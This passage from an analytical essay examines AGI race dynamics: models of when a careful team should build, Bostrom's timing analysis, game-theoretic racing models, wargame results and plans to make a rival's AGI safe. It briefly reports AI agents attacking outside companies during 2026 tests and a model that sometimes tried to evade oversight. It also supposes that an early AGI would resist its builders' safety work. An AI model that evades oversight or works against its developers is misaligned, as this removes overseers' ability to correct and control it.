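On the threshold view, s stays at zero until the work is nearly complete. Building now gives a 2% chance of a good outcome, compared with 5% from staying out, because whenever the team wins, it replaces a rival's small chance of success with certain disaster. Building after one year gives 3.5%, and after two years 4.5%.

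Suppose the team could finish the theory in four years, when q would be 2% and s would be 90%. Waiting would then give 6.7%, which supports Yudkowsky's and Nesov's advice, given their premise. But the team would almost certainly lose the race, and waiting would improve on staying out by less than two points. Nesov might object that a careless rival has no real chance of hitting so small a target. If r is zero, building early gives 0% and waiting gives 1.8%, so waiting is still better.

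A team that is unsure which view is right can average the results under each, weighted by its confidence in that view. Waiting four years gives 6.7% on either view, while building after one year gives 3.5% on the threshold view and 18.5% on the graded view. With these numbers, the team should wait four years only if it is at least 79% confident in the threshold view.

### Making a rival's AGI safer

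Suppose the team builds nothing but raises r from 5% to 20% for whichever rival launches first. W is then 20%, which is higher than in any row of the table. If the team could do this and also build after one year, W would be 29%.

Raising r by one point adds (1 − q) points to W, while raising s by one point adds q. A team with less than an even chance of winning therefore improves W more by raising r than by raising s by the same amount. But it can raise r only if its rivals accept its help.

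### Numbers that nobody can measure well

Rearranging the formula gives W − r = q(s − r), so joining the race improves humanity's chances only if the team's AGI is more likely to be safe than its rival's. Suppose the team in the example believes that s is 20% today, but the true figure is 3%. Building now would lower the chance of a good outcome from 5% to 3.8%, and a faster team would lower it further.

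Smaller errors can change the best time to build. In the example, the year of research is worthwhile only if q is still above 20% when it ends. If q stays at 30%, the research has to raise s above 35%. Few teams could estimate either number that precisely.

Estimates of r vary even more. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses the 75% chance of catastrophe estimated by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, but notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10%. If those researchers are right, an ordinary developer's AGI is at least 90% likely to avoid catastrophe, and a careful team's AGI would have to be safer than that before racing made sense. Gan adds that nobody has measured how much risk a given amount of safety research removes, so the growth of s is also a guess.

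Teams are especially poor judges of their own s. Looking back at his early plans, Yudkowsky found that he had claimed to allow for a fundamental mistake and had given careful reasons for tolerating the risk. He concluded that he could argue this way only because he did not understand the problem well enough to see how the plans would fail. A team may therefore sincerely report a high s when its actual s is low.

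Another commenter in the thread thought it "not wrong" in principle to drop some precautions to beat a more reckless competitor, but said people go wrong by applying the argument in a biased way. Builders stand to gain money and prestige if they go ahead, and they know their own precautions in detail but may see little of their rivals'. Both biases make s − r look larger than it is. If several careful teams each wait until their own estimate of s is high enough, the first to build may be the one that overestimated it most.

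### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

The analysis so far has treated a good outcome as equally valuable whenever it arrives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) also counts delay as a harm, because people go on dying of disease and old age until a superintelligence can cure them. He compares launching one to risky surgery on a patient who will die without it.

Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 more years on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with a safe one, which is how long people would last if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. A failed launch kills everyone at once. Launching immediately is then better than never launching if

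(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where x is the risk of failure. This holds for any risk below about 97%. If a safe superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

A team can also launch later, when the risk is lower. Bostrom supposes that safety work removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk each year, while one person in 40 dies each year of other causes. These are some of the waiting times that maximise life expectancy:

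| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting is worthwhile as long as another year reduces the risk by more than the share of people who would die of ordinary causes in that time. If the risk falls by 10% a year, people should launch once it is down to about 19%. Another year would then remove about two percentage points of risk, but about 2% of people would die before they could benefit. The wait is short when progress is very fast, because the work is soon done, and waiting is usually pointless when progress is very slow.

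Some results depend heavily on how people value the future. With a starting risk of 50% and progress of 1% a year, the best wait is zero. If people discount future years by 3% a year, the best wait becomes 29 years. If they also expect life after a successful launch to be twice as good, it returns to zero. Bostrom adds that giving extra weight to the old, the sick and the poor favours launching earlier, because these groups have less to lose and may not be able to wait.

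The constant death rate overstates how many people would die during a short wait. The rate is one in 40, or 2.5% a year, but the 170,000 daily deaths that Bostrom cites come to about 0.8% of the world's population a year. Most people alive today will die decades from now. With realistic death rates, many of the waits in the table would be longer.

Bostrom's advice about when to pause comes from a more detailed version, in which the speed of safety work changes. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once they have one, they can examine the real thing and use it to help with the research, which produces a "safety windfall" until the easier problems run out. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the risk falls at these rates:

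| Period | Length | Yearly fall in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Before AGI | 5 years | 5% |
| Just after AGI becomes possible | 3.6 months | 70% |
| Next | 1 year | 25% |
| Next | 5 years | 5% |
| Afterwards | No limit | 2% |

The risk falls by about 30% in the 3.6 months after AGI arrives, compared with 23% in the five years before. The best pause before launch is 3.6 months if the starting risk is 5%, about 9 months if it is 20%, and 1.3 years if it is 50%. Bostrom sums up the best approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If people could also bring AGI forward, and the starting risk were 20%, they would do best to build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years before launch.

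Pauses of 3.6 months and 1.3 years recur throughout his results because he assumes that progress slows down at those points. His calculations show that a short, late pause is best if there is a windfall of this kind, but they aren't evidence that there will be one. Amodei's observation that researchers can learn more from current models than from those of 2023 gives the idea some support.

Bostrom also considers a developer that runs safety tests during the pause and uses the results to decide when to launch. In the same scenario, but with the starting risk unknown, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. The tests he imagines can identify a terrible system but usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They also help only if the people in charge are willing to delay after a bad result.

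### Whether late is the best time

In Gan's model, an earlier pause usually works better. The model begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work, which takes 18 months at full speed. Without a pause, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If the company pauses for 12 months at the start and moves its research computers to safety work, the chance falls to 15%.

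Gan then looked for conditions that would favour waiting. The best date for the pause did not change if safety research became three times as productive by the end. It moved by only two months if half of what researchers learned from the first models no longer applied to the last ones. A clearly later pause was best only when both assumptions held. In that case, pausing in the tenth month left a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% for pausing at the start.

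An early pause works well because its lessons protect every later model and because a company takes little risk by pausing while its models are weak. Gan includes the danger of continuing to run a powerful model during the pause, and places three quarters of the total danger in the last three months. In his main calculation, Bostrom assumes that an AGI is harmless until its owners launch it, which is doubtful given that agents attacked outside companies during tests in 2026.

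The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, since even Gan's earliest pause comes after AI has automated software engineering. A team could follow both by moving quickly until its AI can do much of the safety research, then pausing before the AI is strong enough to be dangerous during the pause.

### If future generations count

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* sets aside the question of which timing would be best for humanity's long-term survival. In the comments on the LessWrong version, one critic objected that people alive today care strongly about humanity's future, so a calculation that leaves it out does not capture what they want. The critic added that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the paper's stance all things considered, but that it may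 be one component of a more plausible view. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, treats the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

If future generations count fully, ordinary deaths have little effect on the best launch date, because far more lives would be lost to extinction than to a delay. The main risk of waiting is then that something else destroys civilisation first. If the chance of that is one in 1,000 each year, and safety work removes 10% of the remaining AI risk each year, humanity should wait until the AI risk is down to about 0.9%. From a starting risk of 50%, this takes about 38 years, compared with 9.4 years in Bostrom's table.

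A larger danger from other causes would justify launching sooner. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs that danger against the risk from AI and finds that accepting an AI risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity. Binder also warns that selfish actors would accept more risk, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger. This complicates the plan of raising r, because a rival that would have held back at a 50% risk might launch at 20%.

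### If rivals do not pause

Bostrom's calculations assume that one decision-maker controls the launch date. Of the ways a pause might happen in practice, he finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use some of its lead for extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he says it is unclear who is ahead now, and that any lead is a few months.

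A leading team may be able to pause for longer than its lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) considers a follower that is six months behind and assumes that it would need about a year to catch up with a leader that stopped. The leader could then pause alone for about that long, or less if the leader's methods leaked.

Suppose a team has an AGI ready to launch with a 50% risk of disaster. The team is certain to be first if it launches within four months, and its rival's AGI has a 5% chance of being safe (r). On Bostrom's schedule, a 3.6-month pause raises the team's own chance of a safe launch (s) from 50% to about 65%, with no risk of losing the lead. Extending the pause to 1.3 years raises s to about 74%, but the rival may launch first. The longer pause is better only if the team's chance of still being first (q) is above 87%.

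For a team in this position, competition matters far more than ordinary deaths. In the first example, a year of research raised W from 14% to 18.5%. Allowing for Bostrom's 2.5% death rate lowers the 18.5% only to 18.0%. If q had fallen from 60% to 15% that year, instead of to 30%, W would have dropped to 11.8% and the delay would have been a mistake.

Each team's best date therefore depends on what the others do. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an economic model of firms developing a dangerous technology, finds that when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rivals stop. Firms that cannot reliably observe one another may then keep developing it, each waiting for the others to stop first.

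## How a race changes the danger

The formula W = qs + (1 − q)r treats r, the chance that a rival's AGI is safe, as a fixed number. But rivals react to what a careful team does. If the team speeds up, rivals may drop some precautions to stay ahead, and the team may then drop some of its own to catch up. Several researchers have used game theory to work out the likely result.

### Cutting corners to win

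Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine a race with these rules:

- There are n teams. Each has a capability c, and every value between 0 and μ is equally likely.
- Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds the first AGI.
- That AGI is safe with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
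- A team counts its own success as 1, a disaster as 0 and a rival's success as 1 − e. The number e measures enmity. If e is 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A team that cuts safety a little is more likely to win the race, but its AGI is more dangerous if it wins. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

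The equilibrium depends on what the teams know. In one case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. "Racing to the Precipice" describes this as close to the real situation in 2013, because researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and making its own AGI more dangerous in that case lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). If that number is above 1, the equilibrium is full safety.

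If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a limit of 1, so the weakest teams take the largest risks. If everyone's capability is public, the leader always wins and chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking the leader.

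The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 2, meaning the most capable team possible gets twice as many points from its ability as it could by dropping all its precautions.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
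| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Greater enmity makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too. A careful team that joins the race can do harm even if it never wins, because the others respond to having one more competitor. But adding teams can lower the risk slightly when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With the importance of skill (μ) at 4 and enmity (e) at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. Only weak teams gamble in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

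Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to gamble. They suggest building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge. They also suggest steering research towards methods where cutting corners brings little advantage, since the risk always falls as μ rises.

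### Whether it helps to know where rivals stand

In this model the team with the highest score wins even if it is ahead by a hair. Real research involves luck, so a team that is slightly behind may still get there first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. If one state's score is higher by k, it wins with probability

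1 / (1 + exp(−mk)).

The number m measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of half a point, a state wins 62% of the time if m is 1 and 95% of the time if m is 6. As m grows without limit, the leader's chance of winning approaches 100%, its value in the older model.

Luck affects whether public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge. In one of the paper's examples, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous only if m is above about 6. Below that, luck matters more and public knowledge is safer. Two states that know they are level have a strong reason to cut corners when the smallest lead decides the race. When luck matters more, cutting corners gains them little, and they quickly become more careful. States that know only their own capability adjust more slowly. Public knowledge also shows some states that they are far apart, and those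 states then compete less. But it is still never more dangerous for states to know nothing about capabilities than for each to know its own.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders boasted about their missiles without proving how many they had. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles rapidly. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, publicly proved a small Soviet lead and set off the space race. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to fit their model, so the cases help explain it but don't test it.

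The best policy on openness about AGI may change over time. Companies now copy each other within months, so a small lead matters little, and publishing what their systems can do may calm the race. If AI begins to improve itself very quickly, a small lead could decide the outcome, and publishing the same information could push companies to race faster.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider what happens if the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster too, for example during tests. If both states affect the danger equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither knows its capability, each chooses only 55% as much safety as before, unless it was already at the maximum. They choose less because each now gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. This version seems closer to real AI development, since the agents that broke into outside companies in 2026 did so during tests.

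A large lead can make a race safe only if the team behind can tolerate losing. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, presents a related model of a state that is behind in a race. If that state is not very capable or the rivalry is only moderate, it holds back from using a risky technology unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in the same model a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high.

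### The suicide region

In all these models a team weighs the chance of winning against the chance of disaster. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the prospect of disaster, however terrible, would not make every team stop. The paper in effect formalizes Legg's retort that somebody else's AGI "kills you just the same".

Let a safe AGI be worth V to the team that launches first and nothing to the other. Launching costs I, a disaster costs each team D, and the AGI is safe with probability π. The team that launches can expect

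πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the team that waits while its rival launches can expect

−(1 − π)D.

The disaster term is the same in both expressions, so it cancels out when a team compares them. Launching is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is. The numbers below assume a prize of 100, a launch cost of 10 and a 50% chance that the AGI is safe.

| What happens | D = 500 | D = 1,000 |
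|---|---|---|
| The team launches | −210 | −460 |
| The rival launches | −250 | −500 |
| Nobody launches | 0 | 0 |

In both columns, launching is 40 points better than letting the rival launch, although everyone would be better off if nobody launched. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". It runs from 20 to 520 when D is 500, and from 20 to 1,020 when D is 1,000, so a worse disaster makes the region larger.

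The result depends on strong assumptions: the rival is certain to launch if the team waits, its AGI is exactly as safe as the team's, a disaster would harm both teams equally, and the winner takes nearly everything. Tan considers the last assumption realistic because the first AGI would give its owner military and economic dominance, but as we have seen, that dominance depends on how long the lead lasts and how well the owner can protect it.

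The size of the disaster, D, affects the choice again if the rival might not launch. If the rival launches with probability ρ and D is 500, waiting is worth −250ρ, which is better than the −210 from launching as long as ρ is below 84%. When D is 1,000, waiting is better as long as ρ is below 92%. A worse disaster therefore makes a team more willing to wait, unless it is nearly sure that its rival will launch. Legg's retort also depends on the rival launching, since it began with the words "if somebody else".

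Waiting may also give the rival time to make its AGI safer. If the rival would launch later with a 60% chance of success, waiting has an expected value of −200 for the team, which is better than launching now.

If the team thinks its own AGI is the safer one, the comparison shifts the other way, because launching has an extra benefit equal to D times the difference in safety. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". If the team puts its own chance of success at 60% and its rival's at 50%, the premium is 50 when D is 500 and 100 when D is 1,000. The teams most afraid of disaster therefore have the strongest reason to hurry. Legg's preference for a machine that would "only probably kill us" rests on this reasoning, which is sound if the team is right about the difference in safety.

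Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", a serious accident that falls short of extinction, would not stop a race, because it raises everyone's estimate of D without changing who gains from launching first. It might have more effect if it made each team less sure that the others would launch. Tan proposes changing the payoffs instead. A regulator could penalize only the team that launches an unsafe AGI, or the teams could agree to share the prize. In the example where D is 500, the loser would have to receive about 49% of the prize for the teams to wait as long as would be best for both.

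### When two countries could hold back

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, presents a more hopeful model, in which two countries each choose between developing AGI at a normal pace and accelerating. The first to build AGI gets A and the second gets B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still wins with probability x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the extra danger.

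When the rival keeps to the normal pace, a country that accelerates gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c from the danger. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 20%, the gain is 24. The table shows what one country can expect when c is below 24 and when it is above 24.

| Who accelerates | c = 10 | c = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60 | 60 |
| Only this country | 74 | 44 |
| Only the rival | 26 | −4 |
| Both | 50 | 20 |

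When c is 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both end up with 50 instead of the 60 they would get if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 40, neither country wants to accelerate if the other holds back, but each would still accelerate if it expected the other to, so they face a coordination problem.

This seems to contradict Tan, who holds that the size of the disaster makes no difference. Tan answers that the RAND model describes the choice before a race begins, while the suicide region describes a race already under way. The table supports this, because once the rival has accelerated, both countries lose c regardless, so accelerating gains a country 24 points in either column. In these models, the size of the danger can keep a race from starting but can't stop one that has begun.

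Even before a race begins, holding back requires a good deal of trust. When c is 40, a country should hold back only if it is more than 60% sure that its rival will too. When c is 240, it needs to be only 10% sure. These thresholds depend on how much danger each country sees, and the RAND model assumes that both see the same danger, which Abraham and colleagues list as a limitation. If one government agrees with LeCun that there is nothing to fear, it will accelerate, and a frightened rival will then have reason to follow.

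The model also has a version with many rounds, in each of which AGI may or may not arrive. Countries can then punish each other for accelerating, and they can earn steady returns from ordinary AI in the meantime. In the simplest version, each country keeps to one pace throughout. With c at 10 and a 10% chance that AGI arrives in any round, both can hold back if the normal pace earns at least 1.6 points a round more than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50%, the normal pace has to earn at least 14 points more. Restraint therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. The normal pace probably doesn't earn more at all, since a company that releases better models sooner usually attracts more customers.

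### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing is a mistake even for a country that cares only about its own interests. By racing they mean making speed the main aim, so that a country avoids anything that slows its own development and tries to slow its rivals'. They start from the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to have in mind and lower two of them.

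| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4, lowered to 3 | 2, lowered to 1 |

They assign a lower payoff to both sides racing because they think supporters of racing underestimate the danger. Losing control of an AGI is only one of five catastrophes they consider. A group might use an obedient AGI to seize power, or a country might start a war to stop its rival from getting one. Rapid disruption might cause society to break down, or people might hand over power to AI bit by bit because each of them gains from doing so. Solving alignment prevents only the loss of control. Preventing the others requires laws, treaties and new institutions, which take time to create even when the technology moves fast.

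Racing also makes safety research less useful. A test that reveals a dangerous model does little good if competition keeps the developer from stopping. If AI improves twice as fast, researchers have half as much time to study each generation of models and use it for safety work before a more capable one replaces it.

Racing alone is less worthwhile because the winner may not get a decisive strategic advantage. It might need to be many generations ahead of its rivals, and before then one of them could steal its model, sabotage its work or bomb its data centres.

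After these changes, a country gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, but it still gets 1 instead of 0 by racing if its rival races. On these numbers, racing is never worse than holding back and sometimes better, so a country that can't influence its rival should race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge the objection that when a rival is racing, most of the danger exists whatever the country does. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, because they think such certainty is unrealistic.

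Their case therefore depends on influencing the rival. Suppose the rival has a 90% chance of racing if the country races. Holding back is then better only if it lowers that chance below 60%. Setting a good example probably wouldn't have that large an effect by itself, though deterrence or an agreement to slow down might help. They warn against taking their exact numbers seriously, and note that the case against racing is stronger if extinction is much worse than domination by a rival.

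In 2025 they did not think the United States and China were in a race to AGI yet. Governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers moved freely between laboratories and countries, and developers gave away many leading models. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, still judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They also quote President Trump's declaration, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If they are right about China, an American rush to beat China could prompt it to start racing. But the argument is weaker for a company deciding whether to compete with other companies, because several are already close together at the frontier and one company's restraint may not slow the rest.

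### Forty-three simulated races

The models leave out most of what governments and companies can do. The role-playing game Intelligence Rising allows more of these actions. Players take the parts of the United States, China and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, and try to develop AI powerful enough to transform the world. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. An independent specialist questioned the three main facilitators about what they had seen.

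The facilitators remembered companies racing each other in most games. The companies stressed safety when they talked to governments but often gave it low priority internally, much as Armstrong and colleagues would predict. Players stole model weights and research secrets in nearly every game. Several teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time, which is weak evidence against the idea of a single winner.

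Races between countries often ended in violence. American companies sided with the United States and Chinese companies with China, and the losing side used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. In Tan's model, a team that does not launch can only wait, not attack. A leader that expects an attack has another reason to hurry or hide its progress, but also a reason to reassure its rival before the gap becomes too large.

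Good outcomes almost always required coordination between players who had strong reasons to compete. Coordination was difficult, and usually came only when governments formed partnerships with companies or nationalised them. Even after players had agreed to slow down and work on safety, deception was common. The facilitators came to think the best outcomes often need an agreement that guarantees the independence of both democratic and non-democratic states. Such an agreement would reduce what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, because a country that expects to keep its independence has less to fear from coming second.

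This is weak evidence about how a real race would go. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report patterns that three people remembered, with no count of how often each one occurred. The designers built the game around a race and wanted it to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, so it can't be used to estimate how likely a race is. Players also lose nothing if the simulated world ends, and their own politics may affect how they play. The facilitators noticed that even American players found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other, so they may be a poor guide to what Chinese leaders would do. The games are more useful for finding moves that a simple model leaves out, such as theft, deception and attack.

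### When every team thinks it is the careful one

A commenter under Yudkowsky's 2008 post warned about biased use of the arms-race argument. This bias is especially harmful when rivals share it. The founders of several leading companies have given similar reasons for competing, as Tan points out, although they cannot all be running the safest project. Dario Amodei has argued that Anthropic needs to be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards. Elon Musk presented xAI as a correction to OpenAI and Google, and Sam Altman has described an American-led AGI as the only protection against authoritarian ones.

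Suppose two teams would each build an AGI with a 50% chance of being safe, but each team puts its own AGI's chance at 60% and its rival's at 40%. With the same prize and costs as before and D at 500, each team thinks launching first is 150 points better than letting its rival launch, when the true difference is 40 points. An unbiased team would launch only if it thought its rival was at least 84% likely to launch, but these teams launch at anything above 50%. Each team then sees its rival hurrying and takes this as proof that the rival is reckless.

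A team may be more careful than its rivals, and if it always dismissed the evidence for this, it would give up a real chance to make the first AGI safer. But a careless team would probably also believe it was more careful than its rivals. An outside evaluator who can inspect both projects can compare them better than either team can.

### The most optimistic team launches first

Even five careful, unbiased teams can be dangerous together. Suppose each has built an unsafe AGI, tests it honestly, and has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one team makes this mistake is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. With twenty teams, it is 88%. The team that launches is the one whose tests were most misleading, and the other teams' caution does not stop it. Tan connects this to what Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called the "unilateralist's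 curse" in 2016. When any one of several people can take an action that affects everyone, the person who most overestimates its value is the most likely to act.

To keep the combined risk at 10%, each of the five teams would have to lower its chance of error to about 2%. A team with rivals therefore needs a higher standard than a team working alone, but competition pushes teams to lower their standards. If all the teams rely on the same tests, they will tend to make the same mistakes. This lowers the chance that at least one of them is wrong, but when one is, the others will probably not notice.

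A team can also learn from the fact that others have held back. Suppose five teams test AGIs of the same design, which has a 50% chance of being safe, and each test is right 90% of the time. A team whose result is "safe" should be 90% confident if it knows nothing else. If it learns that the other four results were all "unsafe", its confidence should fall to about 0.1%. In a real race it might never find out, because competitors keep their results secret, and a rival that hasn't launched may not have finished building. The team could ask its rivals what they found, but asking would reveal how close it is to launching, and they might respond by launching first.

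## Making another team's AGI safe

Legg wanted to maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI, but he did not specify who would build it. A team that will probably lose the race does more good by making the winner's AGI safer than by making its own safer by the same amount. Such a team does not have to be fast, but it needs the winner's cooperation at the point when the winner has the most to lose by slowing down.

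### Legg's plan to back several teams

Legg described one way to get that cooperation in a 2009 blog post, "Funding safe AGI". His impression was that the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, saw only one hope of a safe AGI: a single, centrally coordinated project working towards a provably correct system. He compared this to betting on one horse, and a highly constrained one, and thought it would almost certainly fail. He proposed a parent organisation that would work like a venture capital firm:

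- It funds several promising teams.
- It drops teams that fail to make progress and picks up new teams with new ideas.
- It develops general ideas about AGI safety in the background.
- When one team starts to make serious progress, it concentrates on making that team's design as safe as possible.

A funder has influence that an outsider lacks. It can require teams to give safety researchers access as a condition of funding, years before anyone knows which team will win. It can also tell its second-best team to hold back, so that its best team only has to worry about competitors the funder does not support. A funder is also more likely to have a stake in the winner than a single team is to win. If one team has a 2% chance of being first, a funder that backs ten teams with a 3% chance each has a 30% chance of backing the winner.

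In the other 70% of cases, the winner owes the organisation nothing. The organisation's money also brings AGI closer and may add competitors to the race. Dropping teams for lack of progress rewards speed, since a team that spends a year on safety can look stuck. A dropped team can also take what it has learned to another investor.

The plan also leaves the most important work until late. Somebody has to recognise "serious progress" while there is still time to change the design. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2008 post warned that a team that builds an AGI before solving Friendliness has created a powerful potential enemy that would probably try to stop the team from solving it.

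Nesov pointed out in 2008 that if the likely winner lets a careful team work on Friendliness, it drops out of the race. Another team then becomes the likely winner, and the careful team has to persuade that one too. Legg's plan has the same problem once its best team stops to work on safety. How much this matters depends on how long the safety work takes and how far behind the next team is.

### When a leader can afford the safety tax

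Suppose the leading team is six months ahead of a rival that takes no precautions. The table shows when the leading team can take on the safety tax and still launch first, counting only the extra time and not the money or lost performance.

| Situation | Lead over the nearest rival | Extra time for safety | Leader finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The safety method is quick | 6 months | 4 months | 2 months ahead |
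| The method is slow | 6 months | 10 months | 4 months behind |
| The method is slow, but outsiders have already done 6 months of the work | 6 months | 4 months | 2 months ahead |
| The method is slow, but the nearest rival stops, and the next is a year behind | 12 months | 10 months | 2 months ahead |
| The method is slow, but the rival uses it too | 6 months | 10 months for each | 6 months ahead |

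Outsiders can therefore help a leader by doing some of the work in advance, leaving the race, or getting its rivals to adopt the same precautions. Otherwise, the leader in the second row can spend its six months on part of the work and then launch, but partial work helps only if the graded view is right.

Some safety measures may add delay or expense for as long as the AI runs. If monitoring lengthens an 18-month research programme by 20%, it adds 3.6 months. If monitoring also makes the finished product slower or more expensive, the company has a reason to remove it after launch.

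An outside team should consider how long a method takes as well as how much it improves safety. Suppose the leader is only three months ahead, and one method takes two months and raises the chance that its AGI is safe from 5% to 20%, while another takes ten months and raises it to 70%. The quick method probably does more good, because a leader that wants to win will not use a method that takes longer than its lead. Nesov would doubt that a two-month method could raise the chance to anywhere near 20%.

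### Fit, access and willingness to wait

Safety work done in advance saves time only if it fits the design of the first AGI. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky said he knew of no technique that could turn a powerful AI built from arbitrary parts into a Friendly one. Such a technique might exist, but he thought the builders would need to have worked with safety in mind from the start. MIRI was therefore trying to gather people to do research more than people to influence another team's project.

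Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, doubted early work for a different reason. In a conversation with the investor Jaan Tallinn, published by GiveWell (2011), he said he expected people working with computers to develop new tools for understanding intelligence. He thought these tools had a good chance of making the Singularity Institute's work moot before anyone had an AGI. This supports Legg's idea of concentrating on safety once a real design exists, but it also suggests that the ideas Legg wanted to develop in the background might be out of date by then.

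Fit is less of a problem if the competing designs are similar. One commenter in the 2008 thread asked how to steer the AGI community so that the best research would be compatible with Friendly AI. The leading companies now all train large neural networks in broadly similar ways, though nobody planned this. The training methods that Chen and colleagues' automated researchers found also worked on somewhat larger models. This is encouraging for methods that correct a model's behaviour, but it doesn't explain why a design is safe, which is what Yudkowsky wanted to know. The designs could also diverge if AI researchers invent a new kind of system and their company keeps it secret.

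Outsiders also need to see the winner's system before launch. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. They work in a secure environment, under rules for settling disputes and publishing results. Anthropic has begun a similar arrangement. An evaluator who is already there when a dangerous model appears has a much better chance of helping than Nesov's visitors, who got a month with somebody else's design. But the company still decides whether to correct the faults that evaluators find.

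It is also hard to know which company to help. In September, OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 Astra model had overtaken Anthropic, though the model still sometimes tried to evade oversight (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI says Astra beats Anthropic. Read the caveat underneath*). Because the lead changes often, outsiders do better to work with several companies than to pick one.

Finally, the winner has to be willing to wait, because outsiders can shorten the delay but cannot make a company accept it. According to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), the leading AI start-ups could in theory slow down at any time. But they were competing with one another, the White House did not want to lose its edge over China, and Anthropic and OpenAI were heading for potentially record-breaking share offerings. OpenAI did say that it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety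 efforts, so a company will sometimes accept a delay that costs it money.

### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

OpenAI once promised to help a rival in this way. In its Charter, which Willison (2026) dates to April 2018, OpenAI said it was concerned that late-stage AGI development could become a race without time for adequate precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI wrote, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

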